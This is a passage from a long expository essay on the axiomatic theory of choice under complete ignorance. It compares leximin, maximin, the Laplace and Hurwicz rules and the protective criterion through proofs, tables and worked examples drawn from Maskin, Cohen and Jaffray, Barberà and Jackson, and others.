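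*State duplication.* Splitting one state can break a tie under leximin, as it did with (0, 1) and (1, 0), but copying every state the same number of times cannot. Two copies of each state give (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), which still tie. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, calls this property replication invariance. Under leximin, the number of states therefore matters only through the proportions in which the different outcomes occur. A completely ignorant chooser may still have no reason to prefer one set of proportions to another.

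### What separates leximin from the Laplace rule

Maskin also characterizes the Laplace rule. His Theorem 8 lists ordering, symmetry, admissibility, separability and continuity, but it is false as stated because it omits linearity. Ranking acts by the sum of the square roots of their utilities satisfies all five axioms when no utility is negative. This rule prefers (4, 4), which scores 4, to (0, 9), which scores 3. The Laplace rule prefers (0, 9), because its average utility is 4.5 and that of (4, 4) is 4. Maskin uses linearity in the last step of the proof and marks it in his summary of the results.

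Without linearity, the five axioms imply that the chooser gives each outcome a score that rises continuously with its utility, and ranks acts by their total score. Linearity makes the score proportional to utility, apart from a constant. To see why, let u be the number for which (u, u) ties with (0, 1).

1. By linearity, an act with outcomes a and b, where a is the smaller, ties with a constant act that lies a fraction u of the way from a to b. So (0, u) ties with a constant act worth u², and (u, 1) ties with one worth 2u − u².
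2. Call the score of 0 zero and the score of 1 one. Then the score of u is ½. The score of u² is halfway between the scores of 0 and u, which is ¼, and the score of 2u − u² is halfway between the scores of u and 1, which is ¾.
3. The average of ¼ and ¾ is ½, so (u², 2u − u²) ties with (u, u). By linearity it also ties with a constant act worth u² + u(2u − 2u²).
4. These two constants must be equal. Dividing by u gives 2u² − 3u + 1 = 0, so u is ½ or 1. Admissibility excludes 1, because (1, 1) ranks above (0, 1).

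So the utility halfway between any two utilities has a score halfway between their scores, and by continuity the score is a straight-line function of utility. Maskin derives the same equation slightly differently in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*.

Leximin and the Laplace rule therefore share ordering, symmetry, admissibility and separability. Adding ordinality and weak pessimism to these axioms gives leximin, while adding linearity and continuity gives the Laplace rule. In this respect leximin is closer to the Laplace rule than to maximin, which violates admissibility and separability. Leximin and maximin both give absolute priority to the worst outcome, and in Maskin's theorems that priority comes from ordinality together with a single cautious choice.

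In the setting of states, the theorem of Gevers and Deschamps leaves no moderate position between the Laplace rule and leximin for anyone who uses cardinal utility and accepts ordering, symmetry, admissibility, separability and linearity. The square-root rule is moderately cautious but violates linearity. Pettigrew's generalized Hurwicz rule can be moderately cautious and keep linearity, but it violates separability. For example, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, starting with the worst outcome, the act (4, 4, x) scores −2 and (0, 10, x) scores −1.5 if x is −8, so the rule chooses the second. If x is 20, they score 8 and 7.5, so it chooses the first. The choice depends on the outcome in the third state, although both acts share it.

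Sakamoto thinks separability is the axiom to weaken. He would ignore shared outcomes only when they occupy the same place in both sorted lists. Together with continuity and an axiom favouring equalizing transfers, this weaker axiom leaves only the rules that take a weighted sum of the sorted outcomes, with fixed weights that never rise from one place to the next. But his reasons concern justice between people, and separability may be more plausible for states of the world.

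### Do arguments about fairness apply to states?

The proofs of these theorems hold whether the columns of the table represent people or states, but the reasons for accepting the axioms may not apply equally to both. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called maximin as a principle of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertainty "two very different things", and he wanted his reasons for the first to be completely independent of the second.

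Hammond's equity axiom is the hardest to transfer to choice without probabilities. A person who gets 1 while someone else gets 5 can complain that others are better off, and helping her may justify a large loss to them. If 1 and 5 are what the same chooser gets in two possible states, only one state is real, and nobody is being treated unfairly. She may still want to protect herself against the bad state, but that caution needs a separate justification. Maskin's translation omits the equity axiom from the list in Theorem 11, but ordinality and weak pessimism lead to the same rankings.

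Sakamoto quotes a thought experiment from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that illustrates the difference. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Sakamoto turns this kind of judgement into an axiom. For every gain to a worse-off person, some loss must be small enough to be acceptable even if imposed on any number of better-off people. He shows that this axiom, together with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance, leads to leximin.

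Suppose, for example, that raising one person from 0 to 1 justifies taking 0.1 from any number of people who remain better off. Start with fifty people at 0 and fifty at 10. Raise one person from 0 to 1 and take 0.1 from each of the better off, then repeat this for the other forty-nine people at 0. The first fifty people now have 1 each, and the other fifty have 5 each. Each step was acceptable, so by transitivity the result ranks at least as high as the starting point, and by replication invariance (1, 5) ranks at least as high as (0, 10). Larger groups allow more steps, and therefore a larger loss for each better-off person.

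With states in place of people, the first premise loses its support. A viewer who takes no precautions might receive Jones's shocks in one state, but taking them would make her miss part of the match in all the others. She has no duty to her counterpart in the bad state that could outweigh any number of good states. She might well take the risk if she knew the bad state was unlikely. Without knowing the probabilities, she can't call the risk small, but it doesn't follow that the bad state has absolute priority.

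Anonymity also has a different basis from symmetry. We treat people alike because they matter equally, and we continue to do so as we learn more about them. A chooser treats states alike because she has no evidence favouring one over another, so she should stop when she gets some. A theory of fairness has no need for state duplication, because people are already separate individuals, whereas states can be divided in different ways. Leximin's failure to satisfy state duplication is therefore harmless in social choice but troublesome in choice under ignorance.

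Separability seems better suited to states than to people. Sen argues that reducing the inequality between two people is a clearer improvement when they are the whole community than when others are present, even if the others are unaffected. How the two compare with the others may matter, because they all live in the same community. But only one state occurs, so what the chooser would have received in a third state doesn't affect how well off she is in either of the first two, unless she cares about what might have been.

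The case for ordinality is weaker for states than for people. One reason to accept coordinality in social choice is that it is hard to compare the sizes of different people's gains. Sen thinks leximin's disregard for those sizes is less of a fault when our idea of them is hazier. But in a decision under ignorance all the outcomes belong to one chooser, who can usually judge whether moving from 1 to 2 matters more to her than moving from 5 to 3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries give her a way to measure this. If she has this information, ordinality requires her to disregard it, and she needs a reason to do so other than the difficulty of comparing people.

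People really are states in one case, when a chooser judges a society as though she could turn out to be any of its members. The economist John Harsanyi gave her an equal chance of being each member, which leads to utilitarianism. Rawls gave her no probabilities, and Sen notes that Harsanyi's conclusion then requires an additional axiom, such as the principle of insufficient reason. Each member's position is a state for Rawls's chooser, so Maskin's theorems apply directly, and she has no reason to split any state because the list of states is the list of members. But the theorems then describe her caution about her own position, and Rawls wanted to keep the argument from caution separate from his reasons for fairness.

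## 1980–1983: Cohen and Jaffray give up transitive indifference

Rawls's chooser has a ready-made list of states, because a society has a definite list of members, but most choosers have no such list. In the 1980 paper *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, Jaffray and Cohen therefore required a chooser's decisions to stay the same when she changes how she describes the states. Leximin fails this requirement because splitting a state can break a tie between two acts. The paper's rules meet it and can still favour an act over one it dominates, but their indifference is not transitive.

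### Events instead of states

Cohen, Chateauneuf and colleagues (2011), in *Tribute to Jean-Yves Jaffray*, restate the theory in words. The theory starts from events, such as "it rains tomorrow", which form an atomless Boolean algebra, so the chooser can combine events with "and", "or" and "not", and can divide any possible event into smaller possible events. Rain tomorrow divides into rain that starts before noon and rain that starts later, and each of these can be divided again without end. Because there are no smallest events to serve as states in a decision table, the chooser has to pick a partition, a set of events exactly one of which will occur, and use its members as states.

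The first axioms require the decision maker's preferences to be consistent across different partitions, much as symmetry and state duplication do for tables. The others are monotonicity, which says that improving an act's outcomes never makes the act less preferred, and transitivity of strict preference. The axioms allow a strict preference when one act dominates another.

Cohen and Jaffray require strict preference to be transitive but not indifference, a condition Congar and Maniquet call quasi-transitivity. It allows the protective criterion to rank (0, 1, 1) above (0, 0, 1) even though both tie with (1, 0, 0). According to the abstract of the 1980 paper, every rule that meets the paper's requirements has some intransitive indifference. This excludes maximin, whose ties are always transitive.

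### Extremes first, events second

The abstract also describes the main result. To a first approximation, the possible rules take account only of an act's best and worst outcomes. The events on which acts differ matter too, but only at second order. Cohen and colleagues write the first approximation as a Hurwicz score:

score = α × worst + (1 − α) × best.

Here α is the weight on the worst outcome, the reverse of Hurwicz's convention. Cohen and Jaffray call this formula "akin to" Arrow and Hurwicz's criterion and don't mention fixed weights in their abstract. In Jaffray's later work, the weight can vary with the best and worst outcomes, so a fixed α may be only a special case.

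This kind of average needs cardinal utility. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice under Uncertainty*, place the work of Cohen and Jaffray among the theories that assume it, and share Maskin's unease about the assumption. The weight also has to be determined separately from a person's attitude to known odds, since experiments by Cohen, Jaffray and Tanios Said in 1987 found no correlation between people's attitudes under risk and under complete uncertainty.

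A simple rule, invented here for illustration, has both kinds of effect. It ranks acts by the midpoint between their best and worst outcomes. If two acts have equal midpoints, it ranks one higher if that act is at least as good as the other in every state and better in some state. Otherwise, there is indifference between them.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
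| P | 0 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Q | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| T | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 |

P beats R because it is better in state 2 and equal elsewhere. Q ties with both because all three have the same midpoint, and Q neither dominates nor is dominated by either of the others. T beats P, although P gives 9 in state 2 and T gives only 0.1, because T's midpoint is slightly higher and this first-order advantage takes priority over any second-order effect.

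Rearranging R as (1, 0, 10) keeps the same three outcomes, but P no longer dominates R, so the two acts tie. The rule therefore depends on which events bring which outcomes. Leximin ignores this because it sorts the outcomes first, and it ranks P above both versions of R.

Arrow and Hurwicz's theory rules out such effects. P ties with Q and Q ties with R, so transitive indifference makes P tie with R. Jaffray and Jeleva show in *How to Deal with Partially Analyzed Acts?* that the same mechanism applies when the chooser knows only the set of outcomes an act might have. For example, an oil company may have a detailed forecast of its profits if a country remains stable, but know only the range of possible losses if the country becomes unstable.

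Suppose the possible outcomes are 0, 1 and 10. One of their axioms implies that {0, 10} ranks at least as high as {0, 1, 10}, because 1 is worse than 10, and that {0, 1, 10} ranks at least as high as {0, 10}, because 1 is better than 0. So the two sets tie. In the same way, {0, 9, 10} ties with {0, 10}, so by transitivity it also ties with {0, 1, 10}. Repeating the argument removes any number of middle outcomes, leaving only the best and worst.

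### Why no probabilities fit

Jaffray and Cohen also found that their rules are incompatible with assigning personal probabilities to events. Three bets are enough to see why. With three states, symmetry and state duplication make a bet on any one state tie with a bet on the other two. For example, (1, 0, 0) ties with (0, 1, 1). If the chooser were maximizing expected utility with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, these ties would require

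p₁ = p₂ + p₃, p₂ = p₁ + p₃ and p₃ = p₁ + p₂.

Adding the equations makes the sum of the probabilities equal to twice itself, so the sum must be 0, but probabilities add up to 1. The calculation doesn't involve inferring one tie from two others, so giving up transitive indifference doesn't affect it.

Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, explain that a completely ignorant person, instead of assigning probabilities, can say only that an event is certain, impossible or undetermined. If there are three possible states, "state 1" and "state 1 or state 2" are both undetermined, even though the second event includes the first. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, likewise holds that complete ignorance means having the same degree of belief in an uncertain outcome and in each of its uncertain parts, which no probability distribution allows.

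If someone represents ignorance by spreading probability evenly, the probabilities she gets depend on how she describes the possibilities. Suppose she knows only that a number p lies between 0 and 1. If she spreads probability evenly over p, the chance that p is below ½ is ½. But she is equally ignorant about p², and if she spreads probability evenly over p² instead, the chance is ¼, because p is below ½ only when p² is below ¼. Jaffray and Wakker point out that the model with three kinds of event avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't change when the chooser relabels the possibilities one for one.

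This argument is strongest against someone who claims both to be completely ignorant and to have probabilities. Schwarz's doubt remains, because a person may reasonably prefer to revise the claim of ignorance.

### Rules that almost have a property

Cohen and Jaffray (1983), in *Approximations of rational criteria under complete ignorance and the independence axiom*, gave a meaning to the idea that a rule "almost" has a property. According to the abstract, they did this with a concept of approximation, which the abstract does not define. A natural reading is that a rule almost has a property when it is well approximated by another rule that has the property.

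The midpoint rule with its dominance tie-break fits this reading. The plain Hurwicz rule with equal weights approximates it well, because the two differ only when the Hurwicz rule ranks two acts equally and the dominance tie-break separates them.

According to the abstract, rational rules under complete ignorance are almost continuous and depend almost entirely on the bounds of each act's outcomes. In the example, (1/n, 1, 10) beats P for every whole number n because its midpoint is above 5. As n grows, this act approaches R, but P beats R, so the ranking reverses in the limit and the rule violates continuity. Under the Hurwicz rule that approximates it, which is continuous, the preference only becomes a tie.

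The abstract adds that rational rules can almost have transitive indifference. Some rational rules, however, are far from having it. Congar and Maniquet's three rules are the protective criterion, an optimistic counterpart that they call hazardous, and a neutral rule that prefers one act to another only when the other two rules agree. The neutral rule ties (0, 10) with (4, 4), because the protective criterion favours (4, 4) and the hazardous one favours (0, 10). It also ties (0, 10) with (3, 3) and every other constant act strictly between 0 and 10, for the same reason. But it ranks (4, 4) above (3, 3). A chooser who treated the neutral rule's ties as transitive would lose nearly all of its strict preferences among these constant acts, so no rule with transitive indifference closely approximates the neutral rule.

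### What independence adds

Savage's independence axiom requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when an outcome they share is replaced in both by another outcome. It is closely related to separability.

Arrow and Hurwicz's rules cannot satisfy both independence and strict dominance. The acts (1, −5, 5) and (0, −5, 5) tie because they have the same worst and best outcomes. By independence, (1, y, z) then ties with (0, y, z) for any y and z, and symmetry extends this to the other states. So (1, 1, 1) ties with (0, 1, 1), which ties with (0, 0, 1), which ties with (0, 0, 0). Since indifference is transitive under these rules, a sure 1 is no better than a sure 0, which violates strict dominance.

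Without transitive indifference, the chain proves nothing and independence becomes possible. But Cohen and Jaffray found that if indifference is still almost transitive, independence allows only rules that maximin or maximax approximates, at least in part. The Hurwicz rule with intermediate weights violates independence. Like Pettigrew's generalized version, it can reverse its choice between (4, 4, x) and (0, 10, x) when the shared outcome x changes. With equal weights, the first act scores 12 and the second 10 if x is 20, but they score −8 and −5 if x is −20.

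The same reversal occurs for any α strictly between 0 and 1. When x is very high, both acts have the same best outcome, so the preference depends only on their worst outcomes. When x is very low, they have the same worst outcome, so it depends only on their best outcomes. Second-order effects can't prevent the reversal, because they only break ties and both preferences are strict.

Maximin prefers the first act when x is 20 but ranks the two equally when x is −20. A rule that follows maximin to a first approximation can repair this by breaking the tie in favour of the first act, as the protective criterion does by ignoring the shared state. Maximax can be repaired similarly, but its ties occur when x is high.

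Cohen and colleagues state more simply that maximin and maximax are the only rules left under independence. This can't be exactly right, because plain maximin violates independence in this example. The 1983 abstract is worded more carefully. Its phrase "at least partly" leaves open the possibility that maximin or maximax approximates some rules over only part of their range.

These theorems describe classes of rules and do not single out leximin. Leximin isn't in the class from the 1980 paper, since its indifference is transitive and its choices depend on the list of states. The 1983 result supports only one feature of leximin, its agreement with maximin whenever worst outcomes differ, and the protective criterion shares that feature. To derive leximin from that agreement, Maskin had needed to assume transitive indifference and to let choices depend on the list of states.

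### Arguments over intransitive indifference

The familiar case for intransitive indifference rests on differences too small to notice. A bather who can't feel a change of a tenth of a degree may be indifferent between 38.0 and 38.1 degrees, between 38.1 and 38.2, and so on, but she clearly prefers 38 degrees to 45. Peter Fishburn published a survey of the subject in 1970, which Cohen and Jaffray cite.

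The bath example lends little support to the rules for complete ignorance. P and Q are easy to tell apart, since P gives 0 in the first state and 10 in the third, and Q gives the reverse. Also, a large enough change in the bath's temperature always breaks the tie, but P and R both tie with Q even though the outcome in state 2 is 9 under P and only 1 under R.

A better defence is that a completely ignorant chooser gives events no weights, so a tie means only that she has no reason to prefer either act. In the tie between (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), she treats state 1 as on a par with "state 2 or state 3". In the tie between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), she treats it as on a par with state 3 alone. These could not both be exact balances if each event had a fixed weight. But she can have no reason to prefer P to Q, and none to prefer Q to R, and still have an excellent reason to prefer P to R.

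One could object that this describes an inability to compare the acts, which is different from indifference. *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance* (2000) takes this view, modelling ignorance with incomplete preferences and treating complete ignorance as a limiting case. It requires a weaker symmetry axiom, which rules out only a preference between two mirror-image acts. Gustafsson mentions this axiom as an alternative to his own. A chooser who then drops completeness can keep the same strict preferences. She makes the same choices from every pair, and the dispute is about what to call the cases in which she has no preference.

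Since strict preference is transitive, every finite menu contains at least one unbeaten act, so the chooser always has something to choose. From P, Q and R she can choose P or Q, but not R, because P beats it. If P is withdrawn, R becomes acceptable alongside Q. This violates Arrow and Hurwicz's Property A, under which only Q should remain optimal. The violation seems fairly mild, because the chooser rejects R when something clearly better is available and accepts it otherwise, and adding an inferior act never makes her reject another.

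A sequence of choices is more worrying, because swaps between tied acts can take the chooser from P to Q and then to R, which is worse than P. Under the midpoint rule, she would refuse to pay even a penny for these swaps, since a fee in every state lowers the midpoint. Every act she accepts also has the same midpoint as the last, so her losses are limited to second-order effects.

However, "second order" effects can be large, because the term describes only when they enter the comparison. With a thousand states, a chooser could start with an act that gives 0 in the first state and 10 in every other. She could swap it for an act that gives 10 in the first state alone, and then swap that for one that gives 10 in the last state alone. She would then have given up 10 in 998 states and gained nothing in any. She can avoid this by refusing any act that is worse than one she has already given up,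 but then her choice depends on her history as well as on what is now available. This is a drawback, though a chooser who uses leximin has a comparable one, since she has to justify her list of states.

Jaffray dropped the second-order effects in his later work. He had studied complete ignorance as a first step towards situations with some evidence. Jaffray and Wakker give the example of a shopkeeper who can serve one last customer or leave for a concert. He knows that 60% of customers own a cheap television, 30% a mid-priced one and 10% an expensive one. He also knows that people buy either in the same price range as before or in the next one up, but he has no idea which.

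In Jaffray's theory, the shopkeeper uses the Hurwicz rule where he doesn't know the probabilities, then averages the results using the probabilities he does know. Suppose that selling a cheap, mid-priced or expensive set is worth 1, 2 or 4 to him. If he weights the best and worst outcomes equally, serving the customer is worth 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. If he puts all the weight on the worst outcome, it is worth 1.6. If the concert is worth 2, he stays to serve the customer in the first case and goes to the concert in the second.

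Jaffray and Wakker assume that preferences are complete and that both preference and indifference are transitive. They also require two acts to tie if they have the same possible outcomes in each situation of ignorance. They credit this principle to Arrow and Hurwicz and also to Cohen and Jaffray. In Cohen and Jaffray's 1980 theory, however, it holds only as a first approximation, and treating it as exact makes (0, 1, 1) tie with (0, 0, 1) again.

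## 1988: Barberà and Jackson compare maximin, leximin and the protective criterion

In *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, Barberà and Jackson (1988) characterized all three rules. The protective criterion ranks (0, 1, 1) above (0, 0, 1), as admissibility requires, and its rankings do not depend on how the chooser divides the states. Blume and colleagues say that Barberà and Jackson's axioms assume cardinal utility, and credit Barrett and Pattanaik with an ordinal characterization of the protective criterion from 1986.

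Other people found the same rule in different ways. Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, trace it to Brewka's 1989 work in logic and prove that it is equivalent to the "no reason for regret" rule that Behringer proposed in 1977.

### How the protective criterion works

Let D be the set of states in which acts x and y give different outcomes. The protective criterion ranks x above y if

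the lowest outcome of x over D > the lowest outcome of y over D.

The acts tie if these two outcomes are equal, or if D is empty because the acts are the same. Blume and colleagues give the example of (30, 60, 10, 50) and (30, 40, 10, 70). The acts agree in states 1 and 3, which leaves (60, 50) and (40, 70). The first act ranks higher because its worst remaining outcome is 50, while the second's is 40. Maximin ties the two acts because the worst outcome of each is 10.

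Fortemps and Pirlot also describe the rule in terms of thresholds. For any threshold, each act has a list of the states in which its outcome exceeds that threshold. The threshold starts below every outcome, where both lists contain all the states, and rises until the lists first differ. If one act's list then contains everything on the other's and more, that act ranks higher. If each list has a state that the other lacks, the acts tie. Leximin uses the same thresholds but counts the states on the lists. For (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), the lists first differ at a threshold of 0, where the first act's list contains states 2 and 3 and the second's contains only state 1. The protective criterion therefore ties the acts, while leximin ranks the first act higher because its list is longer.

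Behringer's version has a more intuitive rationale. Act x beats y if x is better in some state j, and in every state where x is worse than y, x still gives more than y gives in state j. For example, (2, 2) beats (1, 5) because it gives more in the first state, and in the second state, where the chooser gets 2 instead of 5, she still has more than the 1 that (1, 5) might have given her.

Fortemps and Pirlot use three acts to show that ties under the protective criterion are not transitive.

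| Comparison | Maximin | Leximin | Protective criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.8, 0.4) against (0.4, 0.5) | Tie | (0.8, 0.4) higher | Tie |
| (0.4, 0.5) against (0.5, 0.4) | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| (0.8, 0.4) against (0.5, 0.4) | Tie | (0.8, 0.4) higher | (0.8, 0.4) higher |

The acts in the first two rows differ in both states, and each has a lowest outcome of 0.4. In the last row the acts agree in state 2, so only 0.8 and 0.5 count.

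Strict preference, however, is transitive. Suppose x beats y and y beats z, and take the lowest threshold at which the three acts' lists are not all the same. At that threshold, x's list includes y's and y's includes z's, and at least one of the inclusions is strict. So x's list is strictly larger than z's, and x beats z.

Three other properties follow quickly from the definition.

- The criterion refines maximin. If x has a better worst outcome than y, then x and y must differ in the state where y does worst. That state stays in the comparison, so x still wins.
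- It satisfies admissibility. If x is at least as good as y everywhere and better somewhere, then x is better in every state of D, so its lowest outcome there is higher too.
- It satisfies state duplication. A copy of a state stays in or drops out together with the original, and copying an outcome doesn't change which one is lowest.

The protective criterion satisfies separability by definition, since it ignores states in which the acts agree. It violates continuity, as Mosquera and colleagues note, and the example that shows this for leximin works here too. It also violates Arrow and Hurwicz's Property A, because removing (0.8, 0.4) from the three acts in the table makes (0.5, 0.4) acceptable.

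### Three lists of axioms

Convexity is the axiom that makes Barberà and Jackson's rules cautious. The table below reconstructs their comparison using axioms from earlier theorems. These axioms single out the same three rules, but Barberà and Jackson's own lists may divide the requirements differently. The maximin column is Milnor's theorem for rankings that don't depend on the menu. Proofs for the other two columns follow the table.

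Weakened state duplication is Maskin's version of the axiom, which applies only when the two acts have no outcome level in common. Strict convexity requires the average of two different acts that tie to rank strictly above both.

| Axiom | Maximin | Leximin | Protective criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness and transitive strict preference | defining | defining | defining |
| Symmetry | defining | defining | defining |
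| Transitive indifference | defining | defining | fails |
| State duplication | defining | fails | defining |
| Weakened state duplication | holds | defining | holds |
| Strict dominance | defining | holds | holds |
| Admissibility | fails | defining | defining |
| Separability | fails | defining | defining |
| Convexity | defining | defining | holds |
| Strict convexity | fails | holds | defining |
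| Continuity | defining | fails | fails |

Leximin and the protective criterion both satisfy completeness, transitive strict preference, symmetry, admissibility, separability, weakened state duplication and strict convexity. Adding transitive indifference to these seven axioms gives leximin, and adding full state duplication instead gives the protective criterion. No rule satisfies all nine axioms, because ordering, symmetry, state duplication and admissibility are inconsistent.

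### Why the axioms lead to leximin

The main step is to show that an act with a better worst outcome is chosen even if the other act offers much more in some state. For example, (1, 1) must be chosen over (0, 3), although the Laplace rule would choose (0, 3). Maskin used ordinality and weak pessimism for this step. With cardinal utility, convexity can serve the same purpose.

1. Split the first state into three. The acts share no outcomes, so by weakened state duplication they compare in the same way as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 3).
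2. By symmetry, (0, 0, 0, 3) ties with (0, 0, 3, 0). By convexity their average, (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5), ranks at least as high as either.
3. By symmetry, (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5) ties with (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0). By convexity their average, which gives 0.75 in every state, ranks at least as high as either.
4. A sure 1 beats a sure 0.75. By ordering, (1, 1, 1, 1) therefore beats (0, 0, 0, 3), so (1, 1) beats (0, 3).

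A larger prize needs more copies. If the 3 becomes 1,000,000, splitting the first state until there are 1,048,576 states in all lowers the final average to about 0.95. This is less than 1, so (1, 1) also beats (0, 1,000,000).

The rest of the proof follows Maskin's. It uses symmetry and separability to remove the outcomes that the two acts share, then admissibility and weakened state duplication to reduce what is left to a comparison between two-state acts like those above.

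Leximax satisfies every axiom on the list except convexity. It ranks (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5) below (0, 0, 0, 3), so step 2 of the proof fails. The Laplace rule satisfies convexity, but step 1 fails because the rule ranks (0, 3) above (1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 3) below (1, 1, 1, 1).

Strict convexity also excludes the Laplace rule, but on its own it would still allow moderate caution. Ranking acts by the sum of the square roots of their utilities satisfies strict convexity, but weakened state duplication again rules it out. This rule ranks (4, 4) above (0, 9), but splitting the second state into three puts (0, 9, 9, 9) above (4, 4, 4, 4), by 9 to 8. So convexity makes the chooser cautious, but her caution becomes absolute only because her ranking must stay the same however many times she copies the state with the bad outcome.

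This may make the two axioms seem less plausible together than separately. Someone who likes hedging and doesn't want to count states might accept both, then be surprised that she must refuse any prize, however large, if it comes with a slightly worse worst outcome. If she thinks a state with a bad outcome is more dangerous when it covers more of the possibilities, state duplication is the easier axiom to doubt.

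### Why state duplication leads to the protective criterion

Without transitive indifference, the steps above can't be chained together, because "at least as high" can include ties. With strict convexity, the sure 0.75 ranks strictly above (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5), which ranks strictly above (0, 0, 0, 3), and transitive strict preference is enough to complete the argument. So any ranking that satisfies the seven shared axioms must place one act above another if its worst outcome is better in the states where the two acts differ, as both rules do.

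They differ when those worst outcomes are equal, as in (0, 10) and (5, 0). Leximin ranks the first higher. Suppose a ranking with full state duplication did the same.

1. Add a third state in which both acts give 0. By separability, (0, 0, 10) beats (5, 0, 0).
2. By admissibility, (0, 1, 10) beats (0, 0, 10), so it also beats (5, 0, 0).
3. The acts (0, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 10) differ only in states 2 and 3, where the first has the better worst outcome. So (0, 2, 2) beats (0, 1, 10), and therefore also (5, 0, 0).
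4. By state duplication, we can merge the second and third states, so (0, 2) beats (5, 0).
5. By admissibility, (0, 5) beats (0, 2), so it also beats (5, 0). But these two acts are mirror images, and by symmetry they tie.

The supposition that (0, 10) beats (5, 0) is therefore false. The opposite ranking is also impossible. If (5, 0) beat (0, 10), then (10, 0) would too, because it would beat (5, 0), but (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie by symmetry. So (0, 10) and (5, 0) tie, as they do under the protective criterion. The method of upper and lower bounds from Hurwicz and Arrow's proof extends the result to acts with more states.

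Leximin avoids the contradiction at step 4. It ranks (0, 2, 2) above (5, 0, 0) but (0, 2) below (5, 0). The acts share the outcome 0, so Maskin's weakened axiom doesn't apply to them.

Ordinary convexity would not be enough to single out the protective criterion. A different rule ranks one act above another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state, and ties them otherwise. This rule satisfies completeness, transitive strict preference, symmetry, admissibility, separability, state duplication and ordinary convexity. It isn't especially cautious, since it ties (1, 1) with (0, 3). It also ties (½, ½) with (0, 1) and (1, 0), which strict convexity forbids. The axioms must therefore rule out indifference to hedging in cases like this.

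### Naeve's optimistic counterparts

Naeve (2000), in *Maximax, leximax, and the demanding criterion*, replaced convexity in Barberà and Jackson's list with concavity, under which averaging two equally ranked acts never produces an improvement. With this change, the axioms lead to maximax instead of maximin, leximax instead of leximin, and a new rule, the demanding criterion, instead of the protective criterion. Naeve also showed that none of the axioms for the demanding criterion follows from the others.

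The two sets of results are symmetric because one can be turned into the other by negating every outcome and reversing the ranking of the acts. This swaps the best outcome with the worst and convexity with concavity, but leaves axioms such as separability and admissibility unchanged. The protective criterion's mirror image compares two acts by their *best* outcomes in the states where they differ. It ranks (0, 1, 10) above (0, 2, 2) because 10 is more than 2. Congar and Maniquet's hazardous rule works in the same way.

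Naeve describes replacing convexity with concavity as a change from risk-averse to risk-loving choosers. Mosquera and colleagues instead associate convexity with risk neutrality, because the chooser doesn't mind tossing a coin between two equally good acts. Ordinary convexity is compatible with both risk aversion and risk neutrality, and excluding neutrality requires strict convexity. The Laplace rule satisfies both convexity and concavity, because it always ranks the average of two equally good acts as equal to them, while maximin and leximin satisfy only convexity.

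### Fortemps and Pirlot's common framework

Fortemps and Pirlot characterize the three rules without convexity. They call maximin Min, the protective criterion DiscriMin and leximin LexiMin. Their main interest is in problems with several criteria or constraints, such as assigning five tasks to five workers, each of whom has said how much he would like each task on a scale from 0 to 1. Three possible assignments give the workers these levels of satisfaction:

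| Assignment | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

No assignment can give worker 1 more than 0.4, so Min ranks all three equally, even though the second and third assignments improve on the first without hurting anyone. DiscriMin ranks both of them above the first but ties them with each other, because they differ only for workers 3 and 5, and the less satisfied of the two gets 0.6 in both assignments. LexiMin ranks the third assignment highest, because its sorted list ends in 0.8 and the second's ends in 0.7.

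The axioms describe how changes in outcomes affect a ranking. In the table, a and b are acts whose outcomes are measured on a scale with 0 as its lowest level, and states replace workers.

| Axiom | Requirement | Min | DiscriMin | LexiMin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation invariance | Adding the same amount to every outcome of both acts, without leaving the scale, changes nothing. | defining | defining | defining |
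| Strong reversal | If a ranks at least as high as b, and b never gives 0, then making a worse in any single state can put b strictly ahead. | defining | defining | defining |
| Weak reversal | If a ranks at least as high as b, then making a worse in any single state can at least bring it level with b. | defining | fails | fails |
| Weakened weak reversal | The same, but only for states in which b gives more than 0. | holds | defining | fails |
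| Weakest weak reversal | The same, but a may have to become worse in several states. | holds | holds | defining |
| Independence for equal outcomes | If a and b give the same outcome in a state, replacing it in both acts with another shared outcome changes nothing. | fails | defining | holds |
| Independence for equal ranks | The same, for an outcome that a and b share at the same place in their sorted lists. | fails | fails | defining |

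The acts (1, 1, 1) and (½, 0, 0) show how the rules differ. Lowering the first act to 0 in state 2 gives (1, 0, 1). Min then ties the two acts, but DiscriMin leaves out state 2, where they are equal, and still ranks the first higher. DiscriMin therefore violates weak reversal, but the weakened axiom allows this ranking because the second act gives 0 in state 2. Lowering the first act to 0 in state 1 instead gives (0, 1, 1). DiscriMin ties this with (½, 0, 0), as the weakened axiom requires, but LexiMin still ranks the first act higher because it gives 0 in only one state, while the second does so in two.

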